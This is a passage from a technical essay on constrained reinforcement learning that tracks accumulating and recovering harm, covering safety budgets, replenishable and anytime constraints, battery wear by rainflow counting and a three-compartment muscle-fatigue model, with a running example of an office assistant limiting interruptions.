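A clock would solve this problem, because nothing in it is random and the agent can tell from the step number how much it has spent. Sootla and colleagues saw the same effect when they removed z from Sauté RL. In one pendulum task, every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given step was similar across runs, and removing z did little harm. In the double pendulum task, the agent without z left much of its budget unspent and performed worse. A designer who tests only on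 runs that start alike could therefore conclude that the harm level is unnecessary.

The level can also matter when the budget applies only on average. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), describes a robot with two routes through a hazardous area. Each route is within the budget, but the routes cross, and a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing exceeds the budget. The robot's position at the crossing is the same whichever route it took there, but its remaining budget differs.

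### A limit on average and a limit in every run

Storing the level doesn't by itself stop the agent from exceeding its budget. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained agents to drive a simulated car to a series of goals past hazards, with a cost budget of 25. Some agents had a limit on their expected cost. Others had a limit on their expected excess, which is the amount by which a run's cost exceeds 25, or zero if the cost is below 25. The table gives results for 5,000 test runs of each kind of agent.

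| Limit on | Running cost in the state? | Starting budget in training | Average reward | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | No | Fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |
| Expected cost | Yes | Fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% | 53.6 |
| Expected cost | Yes | Random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Expected excess | Yes | Fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
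| Expected excess | Yes | Random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |

All the averages are below 25, yet the agents with a limit on expected cost went over budget in about a third of runs, and by a wide margin when they did. Their averages stayed low because low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. Limiting the excess over budget removed most of it, but also reduced the reward somewhat.

A designer can also move between the two kinds of limit by changing the size of a penalty. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) store the cost so far and apply no penalty while it is within the budget. At the step where it exceeds the budget, the penalty is λ times the whole cost so far, and from then on it is λ times each new cost. This is the increment construction with a threshold curve. There is no limit when λ is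 zero, and the limit holds in every run when λ is infinite.

For values in between, we can bound the chance of overspending. Suppose an unrestricted assistant earns 100 units of reward a day on average, and the best assistant that never overspends earns 60. An assistant trained with the penalty can't incur more than 40 units of penalty a day on average, or it would do better by never overspending. Each day over budget loses at least eight minutes, so with λ = 100 the penalty for that day is at least 800 units. The assistant can therefore overspend on at most 40/800, or 5 percent, of days.

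### A budget that refills with rest

A fixed budget can't represent recovering harm, because quiet time never gives anything back. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, study budgets that refill up to a cap, such as a battery charged by solar panels. If B is what remains, the update is

B′ = min(B + refill, cap) − spending,

and any refill above the cap is lost. Let the assistant's cap be 8 minutes and its refill 1 minute per step. The assistant starts with a full budget and interrupts whenever it can.

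| Step | Budget before | After refill | Spent | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 (refill lost) | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From step 5 on, the assistant can interrupt once every four steps, for a total of 13 interruptions in a 48-step day. If it stays silent for the first half of the day, the cap prevents it from saving up the refills, so it can interrupt only seven times in the second half. The schedule starts with a burst of interruptions because refills are lost while the budget is full.

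The spent part of the budget, cap − B, is a harm level that falls by one minute per step and never drops below zero. A refilling budget is therefore the fixed-rate recovery from the earlier sections, with an upper limit on the harm level. For harm that fades in proportion to its size, each step would instead restore a fixed share of the spent part, and the cap would never cut the refill short.

If the budget can refill, the limit must hold at every step, which McMahan and Zhu (2024) call an anytime constraint in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. With a fixed budget, a check at the end of the day is enough, because an agent that overspends at noon is still over budget in the evening. With refills, the agent could be back within the budget by then, and the check would miss the violation. In McMahan and Zhu's example, refuelling a car counts as a negative cost, but the car can't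 drive on fuel that it will buy later, however low its average consumption is.

*Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) guards against overspending by pausing use of the budget when it runs low. If the remaining budget is smaller than the most that one action could use, the agent takes an action that spends nothing and lets the budget refill. Under this rule, the assistant stays silent whenever less than four minutes remain. The rule needs no forecast of future refills, but it requires an upper bound on the harm of a single action. Yang and colleagues handle uncertain refills by making the agent conserve its budget in advance while still letting it use whatever arrives. In the worst case over long runs, their basic algorithm comes as close to the best possible result as the best known algorithm for budgets that never refill.

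### How many states a harm level adds

A learner that keeps a table needs an entry for every combination of ordinary state, harm levels and action. If the designer tracks k harm levels and divides each into m steps, the table grows by a factor of mᵏ. With 50 steps for each of three levels, say annoyance, fatigue and distrust, the factor is 50³ = 125,000. A task with 100 ordinary states and two actions would go from 200 entries to 25 million.

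The number of levels that matter can be much smaller. In the SCPO example, adding the accumulated cost turns 2 states into 20. But the agent should act the same way however far it is over budget, so it can store only the values 0 to 5 and "over", which leaves 14 states. McMahan and Zhu build the list of levels forward from the start of the run, including only those that safe actions can reach. With this method, the assistant's budget needs three levels instead of 50.

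Castellano and colleagues reduce the number of actions the learner must consider by computing the smallest budget with which each action is still safe. This minimum is the damage the action may do immediately plus the smallest budget needed afterwards, in the worst case over possible next states and assuming the best later actions. The computation starts with every minimum budget at zero and applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. The learner can then ignore any action whose minimum exceeds the remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* also uses the remaining budget to rule out actions when learning from stored data.

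### Rounding

Real costs are rarely exact multiples of a convenient unit, so McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a unit ℓ. The recorded total can then fall short of the true one by up to ℓ per step, or Hℓ over H steps. With a unit of 0.1 minutes and 48 steps, the error could reach 4.8 minutes, more than half the assistant's eight-minute budget. Keeping the error within 0.4 minutes requires a unit of 0.4/48 of a minute, which divides the budget into 960 units.

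Recovery limits this error, because old rounding errors fade with the harm. If a fraction ρ of the level survives each step, the total error is at most ℓ/(1 − ρ), however long the run. That is 2ℓ for a level that halves each step and 10ℓ for one that keeps 90 percent. But rounding to the nearest grid point can also stop recovery. On a grid of 0.1, a level of 0.4 that should fade to 0.36 rounds back to 0.4, so the modelled harm never fades. Rounding down avoids this but makes the worker appear to recover too fast.

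Near a threshold, even a tiny error can have a large effect. Rounding costs down lets the agent earn at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit, but it may slightly exceed that limit. The designer can prevent this by giving the algorithm a smaller budget. But reducing the assistant's budget by 5 percent, from 8 minutes to 7.6, halves the number of times it can interrupt, from two to one.

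### When the exact problem is hard

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight a bag can hold. They represent it as a task with a single ordinary state and two actions, in which the agent decides at step i whether to pack item i. Packing the item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, and the budget is the bag's capacity, so the best policy is the best way to fill the bag. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects all of them is NP-hard.

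The same construction works for a threshold harm whose penalty exceeds the total available reward, because the agent must then collect as much reward as it can while staying below the threshold. By contrast, if the agent may choose actions at random, linear programming can find the best policy under a limit on expected cost in polynomial time.

The difficulty depends on how many different totals the agent might have to tell apart. Fifteen yes-or-no choices can produce 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, totals if every item has an unrelated weight, but most of these coincide if all the weights are small whole numbers. McMahan and Zhu show that when costs need at most k binary digits, one budget over H steps produces at most H × 2^(k+1) totals, which is 1,536 for 48 steps and four digits. Each further budget multiplies the bound by the same factor, so two budgets raise it to about 2.4 million. The exact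 method runs in polynomial time when the number of budgets is fixed and k grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size.

In tests on knapsack tasks with random costs, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. An approximate method that could exceed the budget by up to 10 percent took about two seconds for 100 steps.

Later work extended the approximation to more kinds of limit. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient scheme for policies that don't randomise, under a single limit that applies on average, in every run or at every step. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers several limits at once, which can be of different kinds. It also gives the first polynomial-time approximation for limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, which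 had been an open problem for more than a decade. The resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limits, and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen amount ε. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can give a better kind of guarantee.

In the 2025 method, the agent carries an artificial budget and decides at each step how to divide it among the possible next states. With 8 minutes left on average and two equally likely next states, it could allow itself 12 minutes in one and 4 in the other. Choosing the best division is a kind of knapsack problem, but rounding the budgets makes it manageable. When the ordinary state is continuous, the policy may also lose up to ε of reward.

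### What the extra state costs in learning

For a neural network, a harm level is just one more input, because the network doesn't need a table. But the agent still has to learn what to do at each level, and it seldom reaches the high ones. Suppose an untrained assistant interrupts at random in 10 percent of steps and the worker's annoyance halves each step. Annoyance reaches 1.75 only after three interruptions in a row, which happens about once in 1,000 steps, or 21 working days. As the assistant becomes more careful, it reaches such levels even less often, although a mistake does the most harm there.

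One remedy is to start training runs at random levels. Sootla and colleagues trained Sauté RL with starting budgets drawn from 5 to 100, and it handled budgets of 40 and 80 more safely than an agent trained only on 60. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that an agent with a limit on excess earned more reward when its starting budget varied, although it also overspent more often, as the table above shows. A designer can set a budget to any starting level because it is only a number in the program. Starting a real person at a random level of fatigue is harder, and a simulated person is only as accurate as its model of fatigue.

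Training also causes harm, because Sauté RL does not prevent the agent from exceeding its safety budget while it learns. Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with small budgets usually exceeded them by less early in training, so their follow-up paper proposes Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and relaxes it as the agent improves.

A budget is also easy to observe, because the program records each deduction. Annoyance and fatigue are hidden, so they have to be estimated, and an error in the assumed recovery rate builds up. Suppose each interruption adds 1 to the user's annoyance, and the designer assumes that half of the annoyance remains after each step when 90 percent actually does. If the assistant interrupts at every step, the estimated level will approach 2 while the real level approaches 10. Complaints or ignored messages could help correct the estimate, but the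 agent may then have to store its uncertainty along with the estimate, which enlarges the state again.

Finally, a level with no upper bound gives a network inputs unlike anything in its training. Mhamed and Gu divide the accumulated cost by the budget and cap the result just above 1. This loses nothing for a fixed budget, but for a recovering harm it removes information about how long recovery will take. If the designer caps a level of 16 at 8 and the level then halves, the model computes 4 when the true level is 8. Dividing by γ at every step causes a similar problem because it makes early costs grow over time. With γ = 0.99, a cost from 500 steps ago counts about 150 times as much as a new one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires got substantially worse results with a discounted running total than with a plain one, and they attribute part of the difference to the discounted total's wider range.

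### Reusing experience at other harm levels

When the designer knows how a harm level changes, the agent can learn about levels it has not visited. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes this method for tasks in which a small automaton tracks the agent's progress and determines its rewards. After each real step, the program calculates what the reward and next automaton state would have been from each possible automaton state, and adds these hypothetical experiences to the training data. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends the method to automata with numeric counters, which are similar to harm levels.

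Suppose the worker leaves a meeting just after the assistant interrupts. If annoyance has 50 levels, the program can copy this event 50 times, each with a different starting level, and use the update rule to compute the new level and its cost. The program then learns about every level from one real interruption, including levels the assistant should avoid. With three such quantities of 50 levels each, there would be 125,000 copies, so the program would have to use a sample of them. Copying doesn't make the table or network smaller, and it works only with algorithms that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

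The more serious limit is that the level must not affect how the ordinary state changes. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which the automaton state does change the transition probabilities. A real step is then valid evidence only for automaton states with the same probabilities. If annoyed workers ignore messages, observing a calm worker read one isn't evidence of what an annoyed worker would do. People's harm levels often affect how the ordinary state changes, unlike a budget that exists only in the program, which never does.

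### Tasks that never end

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) applies the idea to agents that work without resets and must keep their long-run average cost within a limit. The variable z starts at 0 and records how far the agent has gone over the limit in total. If the assistant is allowed eight minutes per 48 steps, or a sixth of a minute per step, a silent step lowers z by a sixth of a minute and an interruption raises it by about 3.83 minutes.

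An infinite penalty, as in Sauté RL, doesn't suit a limit that the agent may exceed for a while and make up for later. Yu and colleagues instead add Φ(z) − Φ(z′) to each reward, where Φ is a curve called the Huber potential:

- Φ(z) = 0 when z is zero or less;
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) when z is between 0 and W;
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) when z is above W.

This is increment pricing, so over T steps the adjustments add up to minus the final value of Φ. The straight part of the curve keeps each adjustment bounded. With Λ = 4 and W = 100, raising z from 50 to 51 gives an adjustment of about −2, and each unit above 100 gives −4. If the curve stayed quadratic above 100, the step from 1,000 to 1,001 would give −40, and adjustments that large would undermine the guarantees.

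The algorithm's shortfall in reward and its total violation of the limit both grow as √T, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. Running the agent 100 times as long therefore cuts the average violation per step by a factor of ten. No algorithm can improve on √T for both quantities together. For the paper's general class of tasks, earlier efficient methods had guarantees that grew as T^(2/3), and the methods that reached √T had no known efficient implementation. In simulations of 32,000 steps on a small task, the new algorithm had a smaller shortfall and a smaller violation than the researchers' previous method.

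The algorithm needs no extra data to handle the added level, z, because the level's dynamics are known. To estimate what an action does, it pools all observations of that action in the same ordinary state, whatever the value of z. The level does add computation. The grid for z has a spacing of 1/√T, so that the rounding errors over T steps add up to no more than about √T, the same order as the guarantee. For 10,000 steps, the grid has about four million values. Running time grows as T^(5/2), so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as much computation. The proof assumes known rewards and costs and a finite table of ordinary states. It is still an open question whether an equally efficient method exists for large problems that need linear function approximation.

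For harm to people, the more important restriction is that z measures accumulated cost, not anyone's condition. After five silent days z stands at −40, and since Φ is zero below zero, the assistant could interrupt ten times in a row without any adjustment to its rewards. To penalize such a burst more heavily, a designer has to add the worker's fatigue to the ordinary state. With 50 levels of fatigue, there are 50 times as many ordinary states. The running time and the guaranteed bound on lost reward both grow with the square of the number of ordinary states, so each would rise 2,500-fold unless the algorithm also uses what the designer knows about how fatigue changes.

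## Battery wear: damage that depends on the whole path

Passing the same amount of energy through a battery can cause very different amounts of wear, so a running total of that energy is convenient but unreliable as a harm level. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) describes a 7 watt-hour lithium-ion cell that lasts for more than 50,000 cycles if each uses a tenth of its capacity, but only 500 if each uses all of it. A cell used only in the shallow cycles therefore delivers ten times as much energy over its life as one used only in the deep cycles. Charging and discharging make cracks grow in the cell's active materials, much as repeated bending cracks metal.

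Let d be the depth of a cycle as a share of capacity, and let its wear be d², so a full-depth cycle has a wear of 1. This curve fits both figures, because a cycle of depth 0.1 then does a hundredth of the damage. Charging and discharging each cause half the wear. In the standard model, total damage is the sum of the wear from all cycles. It isn't additive over time steps, because a cycle can last many steps and have smaller cycles inside it.

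### Counting the cycles

Engineers find the cycles with *rainflow counting*, which *Online estimation of driving events and fatigue damage on vehicles* (2016) credits to Matsuishi and Endo. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that first reduces the battery's history to its turning points, the charge levels at which it switched between charging and discharging. The program takes four turning points in a row and compares the three distances between neighboring points. If the middle distance is no larger than either of the others, it counts that distance as a full cycle, deletes the middle two points and joins the outer two. Otherwise it moves one point along. When it can delete nothing more, it counts each remaining stretch between neighboring points as half a cycle.

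Suppose a battery goes from 20 percent charge to 70, down to 50, up to 90 and back to 20. The first four points are 20, 70, 50 and 90, with distances of 50, 20 and 40 between them. The middle distance is the smallest, so the program counts a full cycle of depth 0.2 and deletes 70 and 50. This leaves 20, 90 and 20, which are two half cycles of depth 0.7. The total wear is 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53. Treating each of the four movements as a separate half cycle would give 0.47, because the dip to 50 would split the rise from 20 to 90 into smaller movements.

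The wear from one step therefore depends on where the current rise or fall began. Charging from 70 to 90 percent adds (0.7² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.12 if the rise began at 20 percent, but (0.4² − 0.2²)/2 = 0.06 if it began at 50 percent. A per-step cost based only on the charge level and the action cannot equal both values.

### A flat price for energy

The simplest approximation is a fixed price per unit of energy moved. Shi, Xu and colleagues point out in *A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation* (2017) that this would be exact if wear were proportional to depth, since the depths of all the half cycles add up to the total distance the state of charge moves.

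A designer can set the cost per unit of energy moved by dividing the total wear on a sample path by the energy moved. In the example, the total wear is 0.53 and the battery moves 1.8 times its capacity, so the unit cost is 0.53/1.8, or about 0.29 per unit of capacity. A cycle of depth 0.1 is then assigned a cost of 0.059, six times its real wear, while a full-depth cycle is assigned 0.59, although its real wear is 1. As a result, the agent is too reluctant to make small movements and too willing to make large ones. Updating the unit cost after each training run helps only if the next path resembles the last.

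### Remembering three turning points

Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, instead add the last three turning points to the agent's state. If c is the charge level, b the amount the agent adds or removes, and p the latest turning point, the cost of a step is

Φ(|c + b − p|) − Φ(|c − p|),

where Φ is the damage curve. This is the increment construction applied to the depth of the current movement. The agent gets no refund when it reverses, because the program then measures depth from the new turning point. When the battery completes a small cycle inside a larger movement, the program deletes the small cycle's points and measures from the older one again.

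Kwon and Zhu tested this on a simulated 200 kWh battery that traded electricity and helped stabilise the grid. They trained a neural network on seven days of real prices and grid signals, then compared it over 60 other days with an agent that paid a flat price for energy. The agent with three turning points earned a higher total reward on 73 percent of the days, and on 82 percent when they doubled the cost of wear. Most of the gain came from less wear.

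The size of the gain is less clear. With doubled wear costs, the reported average gain over all days is 176.5, which is higher than the reported average of 172.8 on the days when the agent did better, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The separate averages for better and worse days imply an overall gain of about 117 with doubled wear costs and about 62 with ordinary ones.

### Is the sum exact?

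Kwon and Zhu state that their per-step costs add up exactly to the wear from a full rainflow count. The two totals differ when the battery's charge moves in smaller and smaller swings and then makes a large one. For a path from 0 to 50 percent, then to 30, 45, 35 and finally 100, the table compares the turning points needed for a full count with those that remain under Kwon and Zhu's update rules.

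| Event | Full list | Last three points |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at 50 | 0, 50 | 0, 50 |
| Turns at 30 | 0, 50, 30 | 0, 50, 30 |
| Turns at 45 | 0, 50, 30, 45 | 50, 30, 45 |
| Turns at 35 | 0, 50, 30, 45, 35 | 30, 45, 35 |
| Rises past 45 | 0, 50, 30 | 30 |
| Rises past 50 | 0 | 30 |

The two methods assign the same costs until the battery passes 50 percent. The full count then closes the cycle between 50 and 30 and measures the rest of the rise from 0. The three-point method has already discarded 0 and 50, so it keeps measuring from 30. With the curve d², the rest of the rise costs 0.375 under the full count and 0.225 under the three-point method, which brings the totals to 0.55 and 0.40.

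Three points are enough to detect that the innermost cycle has closed, but not to identify the larger movements around it. When movements shrink over time, the oldest points mark the largest ones, so discarding the oldest point first loses the most important information. Keeping 0, 50 and 30 and ignoring the small cycle between 45 and 35 would give a total of 0.54, close to the correct 0.55.

The other discrepancy comes from the damage curve. Kwon and Zhu apply Φ(d) = αe^(βd), with α = 0.0045 and β = 1.3, to each half cycle. At zero depth this equals α, so every half cycle adds a fixed 0.0045 of damage, however shallow it is. The differences in Φ leave this amount out because each starts from the value already reached, so they sum to Φ(d) − α over a half cycle. The proof in the paper's appendix sets Φ to zero at the start of a movement, although the formula gives α.

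This changes which behavior looks harmful. The formula assigns damage of about 0.0051 to a half cycle of depth 0.1 and 0.0165 to one of full depth, so ten shallow half cycles do about three times the damage of one deep one. Kwon and Zhu therefore conclude that one long, deep cycle is usually preferable to several short ones. The per-step costs add up to 0.0006 and 0.0120 instead, so ten shallow half cycles do about half the damage of a deep one. In the cell that Xu and colleagues describe, they do a tenth of the damage, so the per-step costs are more realistic than the formula they are supposed to reproduce. The convex model by Shi and colleagues, which Kwon and Zhu cite for their constants, also has an exponential curve but multiplies it by the depth d, so a cycle of zero depth does no damage.

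A designer could include the fixed cost by adding α whenever the battery switches between charging and discharging. Restoring the discarded turning points is harder because their number can grow.

### When no fixed number of variables is enough

Physicists have studied the same kind of memory in magnets. The *Preisach model* represents a material as a large collection of switches. Each switch turns on when an input, such as a magnetic field, rises past an upper threshold, and turns off when the input falls past a lower one. Between the thresholds, the switch's position depends on earlier values of the input. Mayergoyz and Korman (2020) explain that the collection retains an alternating series of the input's dominant high and low points. A larger movement erases the smaller ones inside it, as in the table above.

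Brokate, Dreßler and Krejčí connect this model to rainflow counting in *Rainflow Counting and Energy Dissipation for Hysteresis Models in Elastoplasticity*. The damage equals the total up-and-down movement of a Preisach model's output, so we can treat each switch as adding a little damage whenever it flips. For the curve d², all the switches add the same amount. A rise of depth d flips the switches whose thresholds both lie within it. On a graph of lower against upper thresholds, these switches fill a triangle of area d²/2, which is the wear of a half cycle.

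Wear is therefore a sum of per-step costs once the state contains the position of every switch, but there are infinitely many switches. In *Viscosity Solutions for an Optimal Control Problem with Preisach Hysteresis Nonlinearities*, Bagagiolo (2004) derives the equation for optimal control of such a system. The system's state includes a function giving the switch positions, because the present input and output aren't enough to predict later outputs.

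The list of turning points stores the same information more briefly, but it has no maximum length if charge can take any value. The charge can always make another, smaller movement within the last one, and each pending point affects the cost of some later movement. A fixed number of variables therefore can't hold every list, unless the designer packs several values into the digits of one number, which a learning algorithm could hardly use.

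The list has a maximum length if charge moves in fixed steps. *The Extremum Stack as Optimal Memory for Rate-Independent Sequence Models* (Frydrych, 2026) shows that a scale divided into L steps needs at most (L + 1)/2 pairs of high and low points, rounded up. That is 6 pairs for steps of 10 percent and 51 for steps of 1 percent. Brokate and colleagues proved that total damage changes continuously with the path, so rounding, which slightly moves the turning points and leaves out very small movements, changes the total only slightly.

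### Layers of charge

Xu and colleagues use a different bounded memory. They divide the battery's capacity into layers and assign all wear to discharging. Charging fills the lowest-numbered layer that has room, and discharging empties the lowest-numbered layer that has energy. With ten layers and the curve d², emptying the first layer adds 0.01 of wear, the second 0.03, the third 0.05 and so on, up to 0.19 for the tenth.

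In the original example, the battery starts at 20 percent with layers 1 and 2 full, and charging to 70 fills layers 3 to 7. The dip to 50 empties layers 1 and 2 and costs 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. Charging to 90 refills them and fills layers 8 and 9. The final fall to 20 empties layers 1 to 7 and costs 0.49, so the total is again 0.53. Xu and colleagues prove that the error relative to the rainflow count disappears as the number of layers grows. In their simulations, the error was negligible with 16 layers.

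Even this memory makes a table of states much larger. A battery whose charge moves in steps of 10 percent has 11 charge levels but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of full and empty layers. All of these patterns can occur, and for any two of them, some future path would cause different amounts of wear.

The next table shows simulated results for a year of trading in New England's electricity market, where prices changed every five minutes. The flat wear price was the average for a full-depth cycle, so it overstated the wear from shallower cycles.

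| Wear cost used in planning | Market revenue | Profit after wear | Expected battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $789,000 | −$2,101,000 | 1.1 years |
| Flat price | $304,000 | $223,000 | 8.2 years |
| 16 layers | $372,000 | $276,000 | 8.0 years |

Most of the benefit came from including any cost for wear, but the layers added 24 percent to profit. In the day-ahead market, where prices were steadier, the flat price stopped the battery from trading, while under the layered model the battery made $10,000. The planner knew all prices in advance, so these profits are upper bounds.

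A good policy may need much less memory than an exact wear calculation. Shi and colleagues study control of a battery that follows a grid signal, where the operator pays a fixed penalty for each unit of energy the battery fails to absorb or deliver. Their policy follows the signal until the gap between the highest and lowest charge levels so far reaches a limit, then blocks any charging or discharging that would widen the gap. The limit is the depth at which going slightly deeper adds as much wear as it avoids in penalties. With the wear curve d², the slope is 2d, so total penalties of 0.8 per unit of capacity give a limit of 0.4.

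This policy stores only two past charge levels. If the damage curve is strictly convex, its total cost is at most a constant above that of a planner who knows the whole signal, however long the battery operates. The result assumes fixed penalties, so it doesn't cover trading at changing prices.

### Training on a proxy

The agent may also train on an approximate cost while the designer judges it by the full count. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for two batteries that must jointly follow a grid signal, with the agent deciding how to divide the work between them. If the agent incurred a cost only when a cycle closed, its feedback would be rare and late, so the training cost uses the same kind of difference as Kwon and Zhu, measured from each battery's latest turning point.

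They describe this as a simpler state than three turning points, but the program that computes the reward still needs the full list of turning points. When a cycle closes, the program deletes that cycle's points and returns to an older one. The agent sees only the latest point, so it can't tell when this will happen. On the path to 100 percent in the earlier example, the cost of further charging jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of capacity as the battery passes 50, and an agent that sees only the turning point at 30 can't predict the jump.

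After training the agent, Srinivasa and colleagues ran a full rainflow count with a different damage curve. They compared it with two other policies, one that split the work in proportion to battery size and a greedy one that minimised each step's proxy cost. The table gives results for three of the nine pairs of battery sizes they tested with an artificial signal. Lower numbers are better, and wear is the total for both batteries.

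| Battery sizes | Proportional: proxy cost | Wear | Greedy: proxy cost | Wear | Trained: proxy cost | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 41.6 | 0.31 | 28.4 | 0.28 | 24.6 | 0.35 |
| 10 and 10 | 50.5 | 0.30 | 47.3 | 0.47 | 44.9 | 0.16 |
| 50 and 50 | 12.2 | 0.26 | 11.3 | 0.36 | 9.9 | 0.10 |

The trained agent had the lowest proxy cost for all nine pairs and the least wear for eight. For the ninth, sizes 3 and 5, it had the most wear, although the paper says it reduced wear throughout. This mismatch was more common for the greedy policy, which always had a lower proxy cost than the proportional split but caused more wear for seven of the nine pairs. For those seven, a designer who compared the two policies only by proxy cost would have chosen the more damaging one.

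With a real grid signal, the proxy and the full count agreed more closely. For two batteries of size 100, the trained agent caused 55 percent less wear than the proportional split and 22 percent less than the greedy policy. For two batteries of size 10, it had a slightly lower proxy cost than the greedy policy but caused about 3 percent more wear. Srinivasa and colleagues trained and tested the agent on the same recording, so these results don't show how well it would do with a new signal.

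The designer of the office assistant could divide the work in the same way. The agent could train on a single annoyance level that fades at a fixed rate, even if real annoyance depends on the whole week's pattern of interruptions. The designer would then compare several trained assistants using complete records of the week, and reject any that scored well on the annoyance level but left people worse off. The records can be used for this comparison even if they are too slow or too complicated to supply a cost every ten minutes.

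But the full measure has to be better than the proxy, and there is no accepted equivalent of the rainflow count for people. Even the rainflow count is a model of wear, and Srinivasa and colleagues didn't measure capacity loss in any real battery. If the designer used the same assumed recovery rate to compute both the training cost and a worker's weekly harm, an error in that rate would affect both, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The evaluation needs separate evidence, such as how long workers take to return to a task or what they report at the end of the week.

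## Muscle fatigue: a recovering harm with a small physical state

A standard model of muscle fatigue needs only two numbers, whereas an exact count of battery wear needs a list of turning points that can keep growing. *A theoretical approach for modeling peripheral muscle fatigue and recovery* (Xia and Frey Law, 2008) treats a muscle as a pool of small units, each active, fatigued or resting. Only active units produce force. Units tire while they work and recover afterwards, so the fatigued share of the pool is a harm level that rises with use and falls with time.

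### Flows between the three groups

Let M_A, M_R and M_F be the active, resting and fatigued shares, which add up to 1. Their rates of change per second are

- M_A: C − F·M_A
- M_R: R·M_F − C
- M_F: F·M_A − R·M_F

F is the fatigue rate (unrelated to the harm curve F(h)) and R is the recovery rate. C is the flow of units from resting to active. When the load needs more active units than there are, C is ten times the shortfall, or ten times M_R if too few resting units remain to cover it. When the load needs fewer, C is negative and units return to rest. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but varying it from 2 to 50 changes endurance times by only about 10 percent, according to *Discovering Fatigued Movements for Virtual Character Animation* (Cheema, Xu and colleagues, 2023).

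This model predicts too much fatigue for work with breaks. *Modification of a three-compartment muscle fatigue model to predict peak torque decline* (Looft, Herkert and Frey-Law, 2018) therefore multiplies R by a number r during rest, to represent the blood that flows back into a relaxed muscle. The best value of r was 15 for ankles, knees and elbows, and 30 for hand grip.

### Six minutes of work and rest

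At full effort, every rested unit switches on almost at once, so M_R is close to zero and the fatigued share is 1 − M_A. The muscle settles when as many units recover as tire:

F·M_A = R·(1 − M_A), so M_A = R/(F + R).

This is also the largest load the muscle can hold indefinitely. It is 9.1 percent of full strength when F = 0.01 and R = 0.001 per second, which are typical values for human joints. Cheema and colleagues state that a muscle with R = 0.2F can hold 20 percent indefinitely, but the equations give 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent.

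During full effort, the fatigued share of the muscle approaches 90.9 percent, and each minute multiplies the remaining gap by e^(−0.66), or 0.517. A fresh muscle is therefore 90.9 × (1 − 0.517) = 43.9 percent fatigued after one minute. A minute of rest with r = 15 then multiplies the fatigued share by e^(−0.9), or 0.407, which leaves 17.9 percent. The table continues this calculation for a person who works in odd minutes and rests in even ones, and compares the results with nonstop effort.

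| End of minute | Fatigued, nonstop effort | Fatigued, with breaks, r = 15 | Fatigued, with breaks, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 17.9% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 53.2% | 65.3% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 21.6% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 55.1% | 75.7% |
| 6 | 89.2% | 22.4% | 71.3% |

Under nonstop effort, each minute adds about half as much fatigue as the one before, partly because fewer fresh units are left to tire (saturation) and partly because more tired units recover. The fatigued share approaches its limit at the rate F + R, where F is the contribution from saturation and R the contribution from recovery. At these rates, saturation accounts for ten elevenths of the levelling off. The recovery rate, almost completely hidden under nonstop effort, can be seen during the breaks.

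At loads the muscle can meet, there is no saturation. If the load is a constant share x of full strength, M_A stays at x and M_F changes at the rate F·x − R·M_F. Without the rest multiplier, fatigue builds in proportion to the load and fades in proportion to its own size, so an advance charge gives the right total. This holds until the load exceeds the muscle's remaining strength, which takes about 105 seconds at a load of half full strength and about eight and a half minutes at a fifth. With the multiplier, the advance charge gives the wrong total from the start, because later work slows the recovery from earlier work.

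The three shares add up to 1, and their next values depend only on their present values and the load, so two of the shares are enough to summarise the past. Since units switch on and off within a fraction of a second, M_F alone is often enough. *MuscleVAE* (Feng, Xu and Liu, 2023) also uses the active share, which determines the lowest and highest force that each of the 284 muscles in its simulated body can produce at the next step.

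### A limit on force or a charge for fatigue

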